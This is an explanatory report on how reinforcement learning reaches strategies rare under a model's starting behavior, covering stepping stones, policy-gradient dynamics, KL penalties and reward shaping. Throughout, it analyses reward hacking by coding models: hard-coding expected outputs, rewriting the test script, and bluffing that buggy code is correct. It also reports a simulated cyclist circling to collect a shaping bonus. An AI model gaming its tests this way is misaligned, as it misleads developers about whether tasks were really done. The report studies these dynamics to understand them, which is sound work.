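# Rewarded stepping stones: when reinforcement learning can reach strategies far from its starting behavior

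## Policies, rewards and distance from the starting behavior

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a person or program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. Researchers have long trained game-playing programs and robots this way. Since 2022 it has also been a standard late stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then practices on tasks that can be scored.

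Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earns reward, so it can't reinforce a trick the model never tries. Yet trained systems sometimes end up doing things they almost never did at the start. The natural explanation is that they get there in stages, with each rewarded habit making the next one more likely. If that is right, it bears on which unwanted behaviors training will produce.

### A coding model and its tests

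Suppose a developer wants a language model to write better programs. Each task has a prompt and a set of unit tests. The prompt might be a request for a function that rewrites "3 March 2021" as "2021-03-03". The tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answers.

The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. The rule that assigns these probabilities is the model's policy, usually written π. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes this process in the terms of older reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The starting policy, π₀, is the model's policy after earlier training and before the first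 reinforcement learning update.

A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the first token to the last. When it ends, the tests run, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, because a program can check the result without human judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, contrasts RLVR with training on human preferences, where the difficulty is working out what people want from noisy ratings. A checker is much less noisy, but passing attempts may be rare and therefore hard to find.

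Each update changes the policy according to the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than the policy's average. A common way to estimate the advantage, described in *F-GRPO* (2026), is to sample a group of rollouts on the same prompt and compare each score with the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight date functions and two pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two that passed and lowers it for the six that failed.

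If all eight attempts fail instead, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. If the policy passes a given task once in 200 attempts, all eight attempts will fail in about 96% of groups.

Tests are also an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. An exploit, or reward hack, is behavior that scores well while failing the intended task. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a simple case in which a model must judge whether a Python function is correct. The model can answer BUGGY and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can check, or it can answer CORRECT, which no number of tests can prove. A grader that relies on tests therefore rewards CORRECT on every buggy function whose bugs its tests miss. If this bluff earns a reward of b, and an honest attempt to find the bug earns r with probability p, training on such functions favors the bluff whenever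 b is greater than pr. When a model is still bad at finding bugs, p is low, so training tends to teach it to bluff instead of looking for them.

That exploit takes one word. In principle, a coding model could instead find the script that runs the tests, work out how the script reports results, and rewrite it to report a pass. Both exploits would earn full reward, but the starting policy will produce the first constantly and the second perhaps never. The rest of the argument depends on measuring that difference in likelihood.

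### How far away is a strategy?

A strategy can take many forms in text, so let S stand for all the rollouts that carry it out, and π₀(S) for the chance that a rollout from the starting policy is one of them. The distance of the strategy is

d(S) = −log π₀(S).

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit of distance. In base 10, a strategy that appears in one in a hundred rollouts has distance 2, and a strategy that appears in one in a million rollouts has distance 6.

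The expected number of rollouts until the strategy first appears is 1/π₀(S), so each extra unit of distance multiplies it by ten. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use this expected number, averaged over prompts, to measure how well a starting model covers the best responses to a task. A strategy counts as distant when its probability is very small, but whether plain sampling can reach it depends on the number of rollouts. For example, a strategy at distance 3 will appear about a thousand times in a million rollouts.

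A strategy's distance depends on the starting policy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how often several models produced the film line comparing life to a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.52% of samples (distance 1.5) and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B in 0.48% (distance 2.3). Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, which shows only that the distance is probably above 3.5. After some supervised training on the quotation, Qwen3-8B produced it 42.8% of the time. Earlier training data can therefore bring a distant strategy near before reinforcement learning begins.

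The number of actions in a strategy is a poor measure of its distance. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its distance is a sum with one term per token. A token that the model was nearly certain to write adds almost nothing to this sum. If each token in a 400-token routine has probability 0.999, the model writes the whole routine about 67% of the time. If a strategy needs three choices that each have probability 1 in 100, the model makes all three only once in a million attempts. The date function is therefore near the starting behavior despite its length, while a three-word command that deletes the tests may be far from it.

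Yang and colleagues write that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning. This holds when each step carries its own risk of error, as in hard mathematics, but not when the steps are routine. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained on a graph reasoning task of varying length. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between model and training data, grew in proportion to sequence length. The share of good responses to which the model gave far too low a probability did not grow with length, and it better predicted whether repeated sampling would succeed.

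Nor is distance a matter of how far the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, have to move. One can swap two units of a neural network along with all their connections, which changes many parameters and leaves every output exactly as it was. In the other direction, a small change to the right parameters can turn a rare behavior into a common one. The KL penalty that developers often add during training, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, accordingly compares outputs and ignores parameters. For a policy π and the starting policy π₀ it is proportional to the average, over rollouts drawn from π, of

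log( π(rollout) / π₀(rollout) ).

The distance of a strategy S is also the least movement, as measured by the penalty, that would make S certain. Suppose training ends in a policy that always carries out S and keeps the relative odds of the rollouts within S unchanged. The ratio is then 1/π₀(S) for each of these rollouts, so the average of its logarithm is −log π₀(S), which is the distance of S. Any other policy that always carries out S has a higher divergence.

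### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is an intermediate behavior that, once learned, makes a further behavior much more likely. The term is common in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds candidate solutions over many generations and keeps the better ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) points out that a score for closeness to the goal may not reward the stepping stones that lead to it. Its example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart, so escaping requires first pushing them further in.

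Stepping stones can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed to reach a rare strategy. Suppose the starting policy rewrites the test script in one rollout in a million. Suppose also that it shows some other habit in one rollout in a thousand, and that a model with this habit would rewrite the script once in a thousand rollouts. The habit would first appear after about a thousand rollouts, and the first rewrite would come about a thousand rollouts after the habit is established. Without the stepping stone, the first rewrite would take about a million rollouts.

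The argument depends on the condition "once the habit is established". Updates establish the habit only if the habit itself scores above the policy's current average, which is what makes it a rewarded stepping stone. A way of writing functions that passes 30% of the time becomes more common while the average is 10% and less common once the average is 60%. So a behavior can stop being a rewarded stepping stone because the model got better at something else.

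Some stepping stones are weaker versions of the final strategy. A coding model might learn to copy the expected answer into its function on tasks with one visible test, where that is enough to pass, and later do the same on tasks with thirty. Clay and colleagues measured a case of this with the film quotation, training Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%. With a reward for only the full quotation, it reached 10%, which they count as a failure. With a reward that rose as the output came closer to the quotation, letter by letter, it reached nearly 50%.

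Other stepping stones are skills that the final strategy uses. Listing and reading a project's files helps with honest programming, and a model also has to find a test script before it can rewrite it. In a second experiment, Clay and colleagues used one hard competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the right answer raised this to about 10%, and also rewarding each of five intermediate results raised it to 92%. However, the experiment covered a single problem, and the researchers chose the five results with the solution in front of them.

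However, a model that has learned separate skills may still be unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports training models on pairs of mathematical skills in isolation. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases still failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chained problems of three to five parts helped a lot if the model had already seen two-part examples, but not at all if it had only the separate skills. That result is in tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they had, and the disagreement seems unresolved.

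A stepping stone may also look nothing like what it leads to. The best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. One lineage produced a convincing skull after 74 generations, by way of images that resembled a crescent, a donut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then ran the same algorithm with a reward for resembling that skull. None of the 20 runs reproduced it, although each had 30,000 generations and ten times as many pictures per generation as Picbreeder. A reward for looking like a skull would never have kept the donut that helped lead to it. Picbreeder relied on people to select images and evolved them one lineage at a time, so it is only an analogy for training a language model. One guess at a coding equivalent is that a model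 that learns to write extra tests for its own work, because catching mistakes earns reward, may become more likely to edit the tests that came with the task.

The kinds of stepping stone differ in how easily a developer would notice them. A developer who reads rollouts looking for half-successful cheating has a fair chance of spotting a weaker version of an exploit. File-reading and extra tests are harder to recognize as stepping stones because they look like good practice, and mostly are.

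### The claim, and its two halves

This report examines the idea that reinforcement learning can reach a distant strategy only through intermediate behaviors that earn more reward than the current average. On this view, if a series of such behaviors leads to the strategy, and each is close enough to the last for sampling to find it, training will reach the strategy.

The first sentence claims that training cannot reach a strategy without rewarded steps along the way. The reason to believe this is that, as Huang and colleagues note, the basic update under pass-or-fail rewards is zero unless the batch contains a success. In the quotation experiment, every model that started at 0.00% was still at 0.00% after training on the pass-or-fail reward. But Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5%, stayed flat for about 40 updates and then climbed to 99.9% without partial credit. It needed no stepping stones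 because its target was close enough to hit by chance. So the claim can only apply to strategies too distant to hit by chance within the run's budget, and how distant that is varies from run to run.

The sufficiency claim, that rewarded steps lead to the distant strategy, looks weaker. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the mathematics model in which they had deliberately suppressed the correct answer. The reward for intermediate results raised its average score to about 0.6, so it was taking rewarded steps, but it still solved the problem in 0% of attempts. Huang and colleagues describe a similar failure in theory, which they call coverage collapse. In the task they construct, the starting policy is already close to the best strategy, giving the best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training raises the average reward at every update, but other above-average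 responses at first crowd out the best one, which becomes exponentially rare and takes exponentially many updates to recover. This is a worst case built for a proof, and the same paper shows that repeatedly resetting the reference policy of the KL penalty mitigates it. It still shows that average reward can rise while the policy moves away from the best strategy.

The necessity and sufficiency claims are worth keeping separate because the first is reassuring and the second is worrying. If finding, understanding and altering the test script earn no reward until the last edit is in place, a model may go through its whole training without learning this exploit, however large the final reward would have been. But the same exploit may become likely if reading the test files happens to help with ordinary tasks, even if the developer didn't intend the reward to contain such a path or know that it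 does.

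## How repeated updates raise a rare behavior

A strategy at distance 6 appears about once in a million rollouts. A single rewarded rollout changes the policy only slightly, so the strategy must be rewarded many more times before it becomes common. The time this takes depends on the update rule, and for the simplest rule it can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

### The update for a single choice

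Suppose a policy makes one choice among several actions. For a coding model, this might be the point where it starts either a real solution or a table of memorized answers. The network gives each action a score, θ(a), and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The average reward is V = Σ π(b) r(b), with r(b) the reward for action b. Policy-gradient training moves the scores in the direction that raises V fastest, which requires the slope of V with respect to each score. A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by its reward and adding them up gives

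∂V/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) V = π(a) (r(a) − V).

The term r(a) − V is the advantage, so an update changes each action's score by the learning rate times the action's probability times its advantage. Probability is a factor because an action's reward enters the average only as often as the policy tries the action. If an action has a probability of one in a million, its score barely changes even when its advantage is large.

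Take the smallest case, in which a rare action with probability p earns 1 and the only alternative earns 0. The average reward is then p. The rare action's score rises at the rate p(1 − p) and the common action's score falls at the same rate, so the difference between them grows at 2p(1 − p). In terms of the probability itself,

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

This describes exact gradient flow, meaning very small updates that use true averages instead of samples. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is ten updates. While p is small, the equation is close to dp/dt = 2p², under which 1/p falls by 2 per unit of time. The rare action becomes dominant after about 1/(2p) units, where p is its starting value. This takes 500,000 units from p = 10⁻⁶ and 50 from p = 10⁻².

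Nearly all of the wait comes at the start. From 10⁻⁶, the first doubling takes half of the total time, and the climb to 10⁻⁵ takes 90% of it. Going from 1% to dominance takes only 50 of the 500,000 units. A developer watching the average reward would see a flat line and then a jump. The film-quotation run had this shape, staying flat for about 40 updates before climbing to 99.9%, though a formula for one choice can't predict the timing of a real run.

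### Common responses pull ahead

The same formula has an odd consequence when two responses earn the same reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, a study of reward hacking, give the rate at which the odds between them change. For training on a single prompt it is

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

Whichever response started out more common keeps increasing its lead until V reaches the maximum reward of 1, which researchers call rich-get-richer behavior. If a coding model passes the tests on some task by honest work in 20% of rollouts and by hard-coding the answers in 2%, training on that task favors honest work, even though the tests don't distinguish between the two. If the percentages were reversed, training would favor hard-coding.

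An action that starts out more likely can hold back a better-rewarded one for a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) ran exact policy gradient on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. Starting from 1%, 5% and 94%, it moved toward the 0.9 action first and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Once the 0.9 action dominates, the average reward is about 0.9, so the best action has an advantage of only 0.1. The update multiplies that advantage by the action's small probability, so the probability grows slowly. A companion paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), proves that some sensitivity to the starting point is unavoidable when gradient ascent works on an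 average taken under a softmax.

Learning can be much slower when the policy must make several choices in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the best action at a later state keeps getting less likely until the policy has learned what to do at earlier states.

### When the reward hardly varies

If success is very rare under a pass-or-fail reward, almost every rollout scores 0 and the reward hardly varies. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general result about this situation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's rollouts on one prompt. The size of the gradient for that prompt is then at most

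6 L γ σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's scores respond to changes in its parameters. When σ is close to zero, so is the gradient, however poor the average reward. Under a pass-or-fail reward σ is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.001 for a success rate of one in a million.

For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/σ². Since σ² is about p, this matches the 1/p law from the two-action case. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the right answer, takes time at most on the order of ln(1/σ). With σ = 0.001, these bounds are a million and about seven, before constant factors. Supervised fine-tuning is faster because it doesn't require the model to produce the right answer first.

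Reinforcement learning can be this slow even without sampling noise. The researchers showed this using image and text classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained each classifier to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not one of those several. On those examples, reinforcement learning with exact gradients failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

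The same pattern appeared in text generation with two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of seven datasets contained many prompts on which the reward was low and nearly constant. On one of them, NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Neither a higher learning rate nor more random sampling helped. With a round of supervised training first, the average reached 0.54. Using only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the supervised steps still gave 96% of the reward reached after the full round. A little supervised data can apparently let reinforcement learning reach behavior that it can't reach alone.

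These models are tiny by current standards, and newer algorithms change the update in a way that should help. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that this gives a success an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as successes become rarer. In the two-action case with exact averages, it cuts the waiting time from about 1/(2p) to about 1/√p. When p is 10⁻⁶, the wait falls from about 500,000 units to about 1,000.

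But real groups are small, so most of the gain disappears. In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, the success has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, no matter how rare it was. Groups without a success contribute nothing, and at p = 10⁻⁶ only about 16 groups in a million contain one. The expected push is therefore again proportional to p.

### Multiplicative updates and the cost of sampling

Some algorithms remove the factor π(a), which causes the slow start. The natural policy gradient changes each score by the learning rate η times the reward, without multiplying by the probability. This multiplies every probability by exp(ηr) and rescales them to add up to 1. In the two-action case, the odds of the rewarded action grow by a factor of exp(η) at every update, so an action with starting probability p takes over after about log(1/p)/η updates. With η = 1, that is about 14 updates for a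 behavior that starts at 10⁻⁶ and about 5 for one that starts at 10⁻². *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this rule approaches the best policy exponentially fast when the learner knows every action's reward.

A learner has no reward data for an action it has never tried, so it usually estimates each action's reward. It divides the sampled action's reward by that action's probability and sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are correct on average, but an action with probability 10⁻⁶ gets an estimate of zero until the policy samples it, which takes about a million attempts.

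In the meantime, the policy may settle on another action. If the common action earns 0.5 and the rare one earns 1, every sample of the common action raises its score, which makes the policy more likely to sample it again. Mei and colleagues show that with sampled rewards this rule has a positive probability of settling permanently on any action, including the worst. They also prove that, without outside information about which action is best, any algorithm whose error shrinks faster than in proportion to 1/t carries some risk of never reaching the best policy. The proofs assume that the learner observes rewards without noise, but they cover any fixed batch size.

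So a better update rule can shorten amplification, the process of making a behavior common once the policy has found it, but not the search for the first example. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, reports training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A behavior with a fixed probability of 10⁻⁶ on every prompt would appear about five times in such a run. At 10⁻⁹, it would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all.

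### A lock with six digits

A combination lock shows how many attempts partial rewards can save. Suppose the lock has six digits with ten options each, and the policy starts by guessing at random. If only the full code earns a reward, the policy needs 1,000,000 attempts on average to find it.

Now suppose that each correct digit earns a reward, and that the policy keeps a digit once it has been rewarded. Finding one digit takes ten attempts on average. Finding all six, one after another, takes about 60, because the attempts needed for each digit add up instead of multiplying as they would without the intermediate rewards. If every attempt tests all six positions and the reward shows which were right, finding them all takes about 24 attempts.

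If only a correct block of three digits is rewarded, each block takes about 1,000 attempts and the whole code about 2,000. A real policy also needs several successes before it reliably repeats a digit, so all these searches would take longer, but the contrast between them would remain. The lock is also an easy case because every partial reward leads toward the code.

### The KL penalty and a moving reference

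Rare behaviors face another possible limit in the KL penalty. With a reference policy π_ref, training maximizes V − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. For each response y,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

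A reward difference of 1 thus multiplies the odds of a response by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so at the optimum a behavior's probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to only about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Training longer with the same reference doesn't change this optimum.

Resetting the reference raises the behavior's probability further. Suppose the developer trains to the optimum, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and trains again. The odds rise by another factor of 22,000, and the behavior's probability goes from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 33%. A third round takes it above 99.9%. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(k·r(y)/β). Training once with a penalty of β/k would give the same policy, so repeated resets have the same effect as gradually weakening the penalty.

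Several published recipes reset the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports replacing it with the latest policy every 400 steps, which comes to about 25 times over the R1-Zero run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, describes resets whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 recipe by Liu and colleagues. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, ProRL periodically resets both the reference and the optimizer's internal state. The survey and *Scaling Up RL* give the same reason for resetting: as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty comes to dominate the objective and updates shrink.

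Even without resets, the formula for the optimum would put almost no limit on how much these runs could raise a rare behavior. The R1-Zero run used β = 0.001, so a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds by exp(1000), or about 10⁴³⁴, and the NVIDIA team used an even smaller β of 0.0001. Neither algorithm matches the formula exactly, because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, but that matters little with numbers this large. The formula also assumes exact averages, which a real run can only estimate from samples. In the worked example, two rounds of training with one reset between them raised a behavior from 10⁻⁹ to 33%, but a run of 5.3 million rollouts would probably never sample that behavior and so would never begin to raise it.

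Mroueh found something like this in a small test. Mroueh's theory describes GRPO with a fixed reference and exact averages. It predicts that if the success rate settles, it will be above the reference's rate, except that a rate of exactly zero stays at zero. In the test, a half-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1 went from 21% to 37.5% correct on average, but the success rate barely moved on prompts where 50 samples had contained no correct answer. Those prompts probably had a success rate above zero, since a softmax gives every answer some probability, so the theory would have predicted a rise with exact averages. But training used groups of 16 samples, and most groups on such prompts would have contained no success.

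*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual KL penalty confines a model to reasoning paths within the reference model's support, meaning the responses to which the reference gives some probability. Strictly, this excludes no responses, because a softmax never assigns a probability of zero. But the claim is right about responses that are very unlikely under the reference when the penalty is strong and the reference is fixed. With the weak penalties and frequent resets of the reference in published recipes, sampling seems to limit the model more than the penalty does.

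### Compounding and stepping stones

Repeated updates and repeated resets both compound, multiplying the odds of a behavior each time. In pure compounding, every stage rewards the same behavior. The policy has to sample that behavior from the beginning, and no other behavior makes it easier to reach. Compounding is easy to confuse with progress over stepping stones because both make something rare become common in stages.

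The test-script example works differently. There, a habit appeared in one rollout in a thousand, and a model with the habit rewrote the script once in a thousand times. If the rewrite always goes through the habit, then

P(rewrite) = P(habit) × P(rewrite given habit).

Suppose the habit earns 0.5 on average, the rewrite earns 1 and everything else earns 0. As the habit spreads, its probability rises from 0.001 toward 1, which raises the chance of a rewrite from 10⁻⁶ toward 10⁻³, even if the policy has never produced one. Repeated updates then compound the rewrite's probability in the same way. The rewards differ by 0.5 at each stage, so the two-action formula gives about 1,000 units of time per stage, or 2,000 in total, compared with 500,000 for the rewrite without the habit.

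The second factor can also change, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues write the change in a response's log-probability on one prompt as a sum over all training prompts. Each prompt's contribution depends on how its rewards align with the overlap between gradients, meaning whether the parameter changes its rewards favor also make that response more likely. If each prompt had its own parameters, other prompts would contribute nothing, and a habit learned on one task could never appear on another. Shared parameters allow habits to carry over, and in the paper's experiments on leaky verifiers, sharing suppressed some exploits and amplified others.

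### Why the rewards must keep rising

The habit in this example was a useful stepping stone partly because it earned a middling reward. If it earns h, the first stage takes about 500/h units of time and the second about 500/(1 − h). The total is 2,000 at h = 0.5, about 5,600 at h = 0.9, and about 50,000 at h = 0.99, where nearly all the time is spent on the second stage. At h = 1 the second stage never ends, because the rewrite no longer scores above the average and reinforcement does not make it more common.

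This limits chains of exploits under a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose a mild exploit, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, passes every test and appears in 10% of rollouts. An extreme exploit, rewriting the test script, also passes every test but appears in one rollout in a million. All other rollouts fail. Both exploits begin with an advantage of 0.9, but the mild one is far more common, so the rich-get-richer effect favors it. Under exact gradient flow, by the time the mild exploit reaches 99%, the extreme one has fallen to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, despite earning full reward each time. At the KL-penalized optimum, the extreme exploit becomes more common instead, since Li and colleagues note that equally rewarded responses keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference. As the mild exploit rises from 10% to nearly 100%, the extreme one rises from 10⁻⁶ to nearly 10⁻⁵, and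 it goes no higher however often the developer resets the reference.

By then, every rollout passes in almost every group. Such a group gives no update, just like a group in which every rollout fails, regardless of how many rollouts cheated. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* filtered out prompts on which every rollout passed or every rollout failed. That filter would remove a coding task from training if the mild exploit always worked on it.

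Hard-coding works when the model can see or guess the expected outputs, but it may fail on tasks with hidden tests. Where it fails, the script rewrite would have a large advantage if the policy ever sampled it. The reward may also have more than two levels. In the NVIDIA run, a program's reward was the fraction of its tests that it passed, so an exploit that passed nine tests out of ten would earn more than one that passed six. A reward model trained on human preferences may have no fixed maximum.

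The ceiling also limits only what the reward selects for. Once the model always hard-codes, rewriting the script brings no extra reward, but the training that led there may still make rewriting more likely because the two behaviors share parameters.

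## Shaping and curricula: intermediate rewards placed on purpose

A chain of exploits can stall when an early exploit already earns full reward, because the next one can't earn more. Animal trainers handle the same problem by changing which behavior they reward. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who proposed in 1938 that a trainer could build complex behavior by guiding an animal through simpler acts.

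Skinner trained animals by reinforcing successive approximations to the final behavior. Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. An untrained pigeon almost never does this, so a trainer who waits for a peck may wait a very long time. Instead, the trainer first gives the bird food whenever it turns slightly toward the spot. Once the bird turns often, it gets food only for stepping toward the spot, then only for being close to it, then only for moving its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak.

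A rough calculation shows why the trainer has to keep raising the criterion. Suppose a behavior varies between attempts along a bell curve, and the target lies five standard deviations above the average. About one attempt in 3.5 million reaches the target, but about one in six meets a criterion one standard deviation above the average. If the rewards pull the average up to the criterion and leave the spread unchanged, the trainer can raise the criterion by another standard deviation, and five such stages bring the average to the target. If the trainer leaves the criterion where it was, about 98% of attempts earn food once the average is two standard deviations above it. Better attempts are then barely more likely to earn food than worse ones, and progress stops well short of the target.

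### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A trainer can stop rewarding an intermediate behavior such as turning, but a programmed bonus often stays in place for the whole run. The system may then learn to collect the bonus and never finish the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which bonuses avoid this problem.

Their setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number. Every move from a state s to a state s' then earns an extra

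F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, whatever potential the designer picks. The proof comes down to a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

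A robot must go from a room through a corridor to an exit. Reaching the exit earns 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 for the room, 5 for the corridor and 0 for the exit. Entering the corridor earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Leaving it for the exit earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, or −4.5 after discounting, so the bonuses cancel. If the robot enters the corridor, returns to the room, enters the corridor again and exits, its discounted bonuses are 4.5, −4.5, 3.645 and −3.645, which also cancel. The direct route is worth 9 and the detour 7.29, with or without the bonuses.

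The bonus gives the robot useful information earlier. Without it, the robot learns nothing about the corridor until it happens to find the exit, but with it, the robot gets a reward of 4.5 for its first step into the corridor. So shaping can change which strategies a learner reaches without changing which strategy is best.

How much shaping helps depends on the potential. Suppose the designer sets Φ to the true value of each state under the best policy, which is 9 for the room and 10 for the corridor. Each correct move then earns exactly 0 in total, while going back from the corridor to the room immediately earns −1.9, so the robot can find the best route by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the problem. A bad potential can draw the robot into dead ends for a long time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns the best policy, not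 the speed of learning.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers learners that keep Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. It shows that a learner given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner that gets no bonus but adds the potential to its initial Q-values. The bonus therefore has the same effect as starting with better or worse estimates.

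Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any transformation of another form can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, if the robot gets a reward of 5 each time it enters the corridor, the direct route is worth 5 + 9 = 14, but walking back and forth between the room and the corridor forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.

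### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent still learning to stay upright was unlikely to reach the goal by chance, so they added a reward for progress toward it. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on every lap.

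A loop like this yields a net gain whenever the bonus for riding toward the goal exceeds the penalty for riding away from it. If the agent receives a bonus for each meter of approach and no penalty for retreat, every lap adds reward. With a potential-based bonus and no discounting, the approach and retreat cancel exactly, so a lap adds no net bonus.

The bicycle bonus sensibly rewarded real progress, but circling earned the same bonus. The agent could keep circling forever, whereas it could reach the goal only once. In this report's terms, the designers had added a rewarded stepping stone, and the agent found a way to exploit it.

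### Partial credit for a whole rollout

The theorem's protection is less useful in language-model training because GRPO and similar methods usually score each rollout only as a whole. If the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, the bonuses in each rollout add up to the same number, −Φ(prompt), which disappears when the group average is subtracted. A potential-based bonus therefore has no effect on this kind of update, and a group of eight failures still gives no learning signal. The bonus could help only if the algorithm assigned credit step by step.

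The partial credit in earlier examples works differently because it depends on where the rollout ends. A program that passes nine tests out of ten receives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it. This helps because it distinguishes between failures, but it loses the guarantee. A policy that always passes nine tests out of ten has an average reward of 0.9, while one that solves the whole task half the time and otherwise passes no tests averages 0.5, even though only the second policy ever produces a correct program.

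### What subgoal rewards save

Intermediate rewards can also reduce computation, as value iteration shows. This planning method keeps an estimate of future reward for every state and revises all the estimates in each sweep, using the neighboring states' estimates from the previous sweep. In a corridor 100 steps long with a reward only at the far end, the first sweep changes the estimate only for the last state before the reward, the second changes the estimate for the state before that, and the starting state's estimate doesn't change until the 100th sweep. If every tenth step is a subgoal with its own reward, the estimates in all ten stretches improve in parallel, and after ten sweeps they lead the agent forward from every state.

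The proof covers only one-way subgoals, which the agent can visit just once per episode, so it can't collect the same reward repeatedly as the cyclist did. When every successful path runs through the same subgoals, rewarding them reduces the number of sweeps needed to reach the goal, without any drawback.

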